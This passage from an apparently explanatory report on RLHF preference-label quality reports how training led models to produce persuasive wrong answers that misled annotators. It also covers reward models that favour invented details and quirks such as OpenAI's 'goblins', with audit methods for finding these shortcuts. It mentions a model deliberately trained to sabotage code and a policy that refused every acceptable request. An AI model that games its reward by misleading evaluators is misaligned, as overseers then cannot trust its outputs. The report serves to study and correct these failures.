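As with other shared biases, a majority vote strengthens an error that most annotators miss, and randomizing the order of the answers doesn't remove it. Suppose annotators notice the flaw in a persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time, and otherwise prefer it to the correct answer 70% of the time. The correct answer then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37% of comparisons, and a majority vote of three lowers this to 31%. The correct answer would get the higher reward only if annotators noticed the flaw at least 29% of the time.

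Training also changes which errors annotators see. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, 45% are obviously wrong and 5% are subtly wrong. Annotators choose a correct answer over an obviously wrong one 80% of the time, but a subtly wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time. Under the idealised formula with an optimisation pressure of 10, the obvious errors practically disappear and the subtle ones grow to 43% of all answers. Accuracy rises from 50% to about 57%, but annotators now fail to catch most of the model's errors. A team that measured its annotators' accuracy before training would not have expected this, because nine out of ten wrong answers were obvious then.

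### More time and better-qualified annotators

Extra time would solve part of the problem in Wen's question task. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so nobody could have read it in three minutes.

More time does little to help annotators who lack the material they need. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, but they could not see the entire story. Nobody repeated the evaluations with a longer time limit, so it is unclear how quickly evaluators would have found the errors.

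Expertise has been tested even less directly. Wen's team hired and trained twenty programmers, then kept the ten who neither cheated nor made careless mistakes. Those ten still accepted 30% of the model's wrong programs before the model's training and 48% after it. Hosking's researchers found far more errors than the crowdworkers did, but they probably also took more time and cared more about the outcome. Neither study compared specialists with other people under the same conditions. Experts should recognise a false claim about their own field faster than non-experts, but they would still have to test a tangled program, or read a passage to check an answer about it.

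### Sources and reference answers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, provides stronger evidence about access to sources. In the study, 475 people used online research to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes of about five or six people were right 80.6% of the time. If raters had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every sentence, a vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled many raters, even though they could search the web.

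Training with reference answers avoids this problem when they are available. Wen's team also rewarded models directly for choosing the correct answer or writing a program that passed all its tests. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong responses grew much less than under the other rewards. On the question task, the models' arguments became unconvincing because they did not affect the reward, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This is a reasonable trade-off for removing the incentive to mislead.

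However, a reference answer covers only what it specifies. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

### Help from an AI

AI assistants are the most promising remedy, but annotators can adopt their mistakes. The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out faults in code. Jain and colleagues call its results mixed because it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

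Their own experiments went better. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human raters. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing the raters the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%, which implies that they judged about 85% of those 280 sentences correctly. The team chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences it reported, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

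Raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence along with the evidence. Seeing only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A labelling team therefore can't test an assistant once and assume it will stay useful.

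*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, produced less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. One group saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, in random order. Another group worked through subtasks that Gemini had set and mostly filled in. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was right, without help and then with it.

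| Kind of help | All items | Items the AI model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Assisted raters did better on items the model got right but caught far fewer mistakes on the items where a human check was most needed, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Seeing alternative answers didn't prevent this. On a set of tests for lying by AI models, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time.

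The figures compare groups and do not prove that the assistance caused the drop. Shi and colleagues also used a model's separate answers to determine which items it got wrong, and those answers could differ from the advice raters saw. Neither kind of help was a critic designed only to find faults. Still, the drop is large and similar for both assistants, and it fits Jain's finding that people defer to a verdict. Similarly, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency for annotators who viewed AI favourably to leave more errors uncorrected in AI-suggested labels.

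This kind of deference matters more for preference labels than overall accuracy suggests, because if annotators and their assistant miss the same errors, responses containing those errors will earn the highest rewards. AI models tend to fail on the same items. In the 2026 study, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model's errors and people's. An unaided human judgment therefore adds information that a second model would not. To keep that information, a team could have annotators record a verdict before they see any help, then show them evidence without a conclusion. It should also measure their accuracy separately on items that the assistant gets wrong.

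Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards is also difficult. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The selection methods the team tried averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Jain's method had the advantage of handling only one task and using a confidence measure that showed fairly accurately when the AI was likely to be wrong.

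Automatic detectors can miss these errors too. Wen's team trained one to recognise faulty programs from a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the programs that had fooled people. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code.

### Where better labels stop helping

An error is a label-quality problem if annotators would correct it under conditions that a project could provide. Most of the errors in these experiments qualify in principle, because untimed readers or a full set of tests had already established the right answer. Whether they qualify in practice depends on cost. A project can pay several people to spend fifteen minutes each reading an item when there are a few hundred test items, but rarely when there are tens of thousands of training labels.

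A team can test whether better labelling conditions would help by having a sample of finished labels judged again under the best conditions it can provide, with responses from both the original and the trained policy. If many labels change, better conditions would improve the reward. If few change but the preferred answers later prove wrong in use, the task has exceeded what these annotators can judge, and the team needs a different source of reward, such as tests or measured outcomes. In the 2026 study, unaided people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, so no way of choosing between their answers could have produced the right one. The researchers had selected hard tasks, so the share would be lower in ordinary labelling.

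None of these figures include errors that nobody can detect, because each experiment needed an answer key. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a new model by reading a few responses may also be persuaded by the same arguments that persuaded their annotators. A high approval rate is weaker evidence that a model has improved when the task is harder to verify.

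## Finding shortcuts nobody had listed: OpenAI's goblins and audits of preference data

Some shortcuts are easy to see, but nobody looks for them. Guidelines can forbid only what someone has noticed, and a habit that seems harmless in any one response may go unnoticed until training has made it common. Teams can search for such habits in the trained model's output, the reward model's scores or the labels.

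### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

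Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again. Many appeared in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI had instructed the personality to use playful language, which explains part of the difference. But goblin mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the pattern.

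Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped the team compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with those words higher. If the words had made no difference, we would expect about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. With 21 datasets, a split of at least 16 to 5 in favour of the words would happen by chance about once in 75 tries.

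Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins appear mainly in tasks where every response scores well. But a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI meant this reward to favour playfulness, so the comparison can't show that the word itself raised the score. Pairs that differ only in the word would be a better test. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a similar test for the word "AI", in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar responses with and without the word for 1,000 prompts. The reward model scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Four reward models from other sources more often gave the higher score to the version without it, so the "AI" versions were probably not better in some other way.

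OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written with that personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Later training can strengthen such a habit, because developers reuse a model's responses as training examples for it or its successors. If three generations of models each increased their use of a word by 175%, it would end up about 21 times as common. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and then of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

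OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports. The company has not published figures for a model trained after the changes, so it is unclear how well they worked.

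The goblins are a good example of how to trace a habit back to a reward, and of how a habit can outlast the personality it started in when developers reuse a model's responses. But OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human preference labels, so the goblins are not evidence that annotators made a mistake.

### Letting the data suggest the features

OpenAI's check depended on a researcher noticing two odd words. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find features in preference data without a predefined list, and applies it to seven public datasets.

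They first used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. The result describes how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct its input from only a few active features. The autoencoder had 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. A feature might be positive when response A uses more emojis and negative when response B does.

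For each feature, a language model then read five pairs with high values and described what distinguished the responses. Another model checked the description by applying it to 300 other pairs, and the team kept the feature only if the resulting values were clearly correlated with the feature's own values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, only about five did.

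These steps don't use the labels, so they show which preferences a dataset could measure. Annotators can't express a preference about something if the responses they compare never differ in it. For example, the annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they answered the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

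Finally, Movva and colleagues tested whether each feature predicted the labels when length was held constant:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, γ does the same for length, and α is a constant. The table shows some of the results, with β converted into a change in win rate.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
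|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
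| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators disliked responses that helped with harmful requests. Developers often combine such datasets, so the resulting reward may depend on how many pairs each one contributes.

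On average across five datasets, the method's features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but they achieved 93% on Chatbot Arena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. The features therefore missed most of what a reward model could learn from HH-RLHF, possibly including shortcuts. The researchers also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. This makes the method a poor way to find the convincing errors that careful annotators miss.

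The largest effect in the table, the dislike of sustainability, is partly a reasonable reaction to irrelevant advice. Political preference probably doesn't explain it, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the request. For example, one user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to consider renting or thrift shopping. The annotators were probably right to choose the other response, but a reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where the user has asked about it.

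### Relabelling the refusals

The Arena voters' dislike of refusals was a more serious problem. In the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small Llama reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly. (The "+37%" in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points.)

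The same correction also changed the Arena rankings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

This is strong evidence that a small group of labels had made the reward model unsafe, but weaker evidence that the relabelled data taught the model to judge safety. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text datasets for surface patterns, found that apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2's safety questions all had the same label. If they were the preferred responses, as seems likely, a reward model could improve its score just by learning to favour apologies. OpenAI's earlier experience with a policy that refused every acceptable request shows the danger. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

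### Simpler checks of the labels

A team can learn a lot without training an autoencoder. The simplest check is a regression on a list of features such as length, formatting and agreement, like the one Sharma and colleagues fitted. It takes little work but cannot find a feature missing from the list.

*UNMASK* extends the list by generating many simple rules, such as whether a response exceeds some length or number of list items. In RewardBench 2, it found that markdown headers predicted the labels on factual questions and that an instructive opening predicted them on mathematics questions. On questions that test precise instruction-following, it kept none of 95 candidate features. The paper notes that this may mean the data has no surface pattern, or that it has one the rules can't express.

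A language model can also read pairs and propose reasons for the choices, as in Inverse Constitutional AI. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that 43 of their 50 leading features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Its features tended to be broader, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and did not include the dislike of refusals or the preference for markdown on Chatbot Arena. But each method found some features that the other did not, so it may be worth using both.

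None of these checks shows that a feature caused the choice. Counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one feature, are better for testing that, but someone has to identify the feature first.

### Searching for a reward model's failures

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated both steps. A language model looked at responses and their rewards and suggested features that high-scoring responses shared. Other models then wrote counterfactual pairs for each feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. The search kept the most promising candidates, used a language model to generate variations and repeated the process.

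The researchers tested Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on 20 topics. Seventeen candidates reached the last test, and ten passed. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked for the assistant's political opinions. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led the language model to suggest spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores for the first two but higher scores for the extra spaces.

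More importantly, for questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a quotation attributed to a named official. When the researchers tested false details more generally, the reward model scored responses containing them 2.52 points higher on average, but the judge preferred those responses only 15.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards like this may be one reason training makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

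The results depend on the AI judge. The team had manually removed candidate biases that people would not object to, but one of the ten confirmed biases was a preference for recommending a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing the user distress. Many people would probably welcome that advice.

A bias in the reward model may also never reach the policy. The search estimated a reward gap of 0.41 for triple spaces, which multiplies their odds by about 60 at an optimisation pressure of 10. If the base policy uses triple spaces in one response in a million, the trained policy will use them in about 60 in a million. Goblins spread more easily because the models were already mentioning them. Rarity also limits the search, which initially suggests only features that appear in some of the sampled responses.

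Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for failures without naming any features. They start with a policy that should write good responses because it was trained on the preferred ones. At each step, they choose one of its most likely next words that lowers the reward. The result should be a good response that the reward model wrongly scores as bad. A policy trained on reversed labels and steered towards high rewards produces the opposite, a bad response that the reward model wrongly scores as good.

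Retraining on these examples made reward models more resistant, on average, to padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words. But the method produces examples instead of explanations, so someone still has to read them before writing a guideline. It also assumes that the steered responses keep their original quality. The researchers checked this with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 but did not collect new human labels.

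Other methods use the discovered features to correct the model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six potential shortcuts from only 50 pairs, including polished or prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Training on data built from such features improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general ability. Ye and colleagues' proposed training method also needs a list of shortcuts from an audit or some other source.

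### An audit, step by step

1. List the features to test. Start with length, formatting, agreement, refusals and the model that wrote each response, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour particular models' styles. Then add features suggested by an autoencoder or a language model. Check their descriptions on new pairs, because a description may be wrong or too narrow. The preference for quotations from officials, for example, was part of a broader preference for invented details.

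2. Measure how well each feature predicts the labels, controlling for the others. If a team tests 32 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold, one or two will probably look significant by chance. Correcting for this requires more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55/45 preference among 32 features, a team needs about 1,600 pairs in which only one response has the feature, compared with about 800 if it tests only that feature. For a word that separates the responses in one pair per thousand, this means 1.6 million pairs, so it makes sense to count words in the trained model's output as well.

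3. Break the results down by type of prompt and by annotator. Skywork-V2-8B had no overall preference for lists but strongly favoured them in how-to guides, where they are often useful. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Smaller groups produce more chance findings, however, so confirm any surprising result on pairs that played no part in the search.

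4. Change the feature on its own, and have both people and the reward model compare the two versions. If both like the feature equally, it is probably not a shortcut. A rewrite may accidentally change something else, such as clarity, so use several rewriting models and read some of the pairs. An AI judge is cheaper than people but may share the reward model's bias.

5. Decide whether the feature is a legitimate part of quality. Direct, relevant answers won much more often in Community Alignment, as they should. HH-RLHF's dislike of uncertainty and clarifying questions is harder to judge, because a needless question is a fault but a necessary one is not. If the labels are right but could teach the wrong lesson, as with sustainability, leave them alone and add pairs in which the feature is welcome.

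6. If the labels are wrong, correct the guidelines first, because annotators following the old ones may make the same choices again. Then have annotators relabel a random sample of the flagged pairs without seeing the original labels. If 80% of the flagged labels are wrong, reversing all of them leaves 20% wrong. If only 40% are wrong, reversing them raises the error rate to 60%. Automatic reversal is therefore reasonable only when nearly all the sampled labels are wrong, and otherwise annotators should review each pair.

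7. Retrain the reward model, then repeat the audit on its scores and on the responses of a policy trained with it. A higher benchmark score may reflect a surface pattern in the benchmark, and the bias may have moved to another feature. Also search any data that will train later models for responses written by the old one. Read a sample of the matches before deleting them, because a filter for unwanted words will also catch legitimate uses, such as most of OpenAI's frogs.
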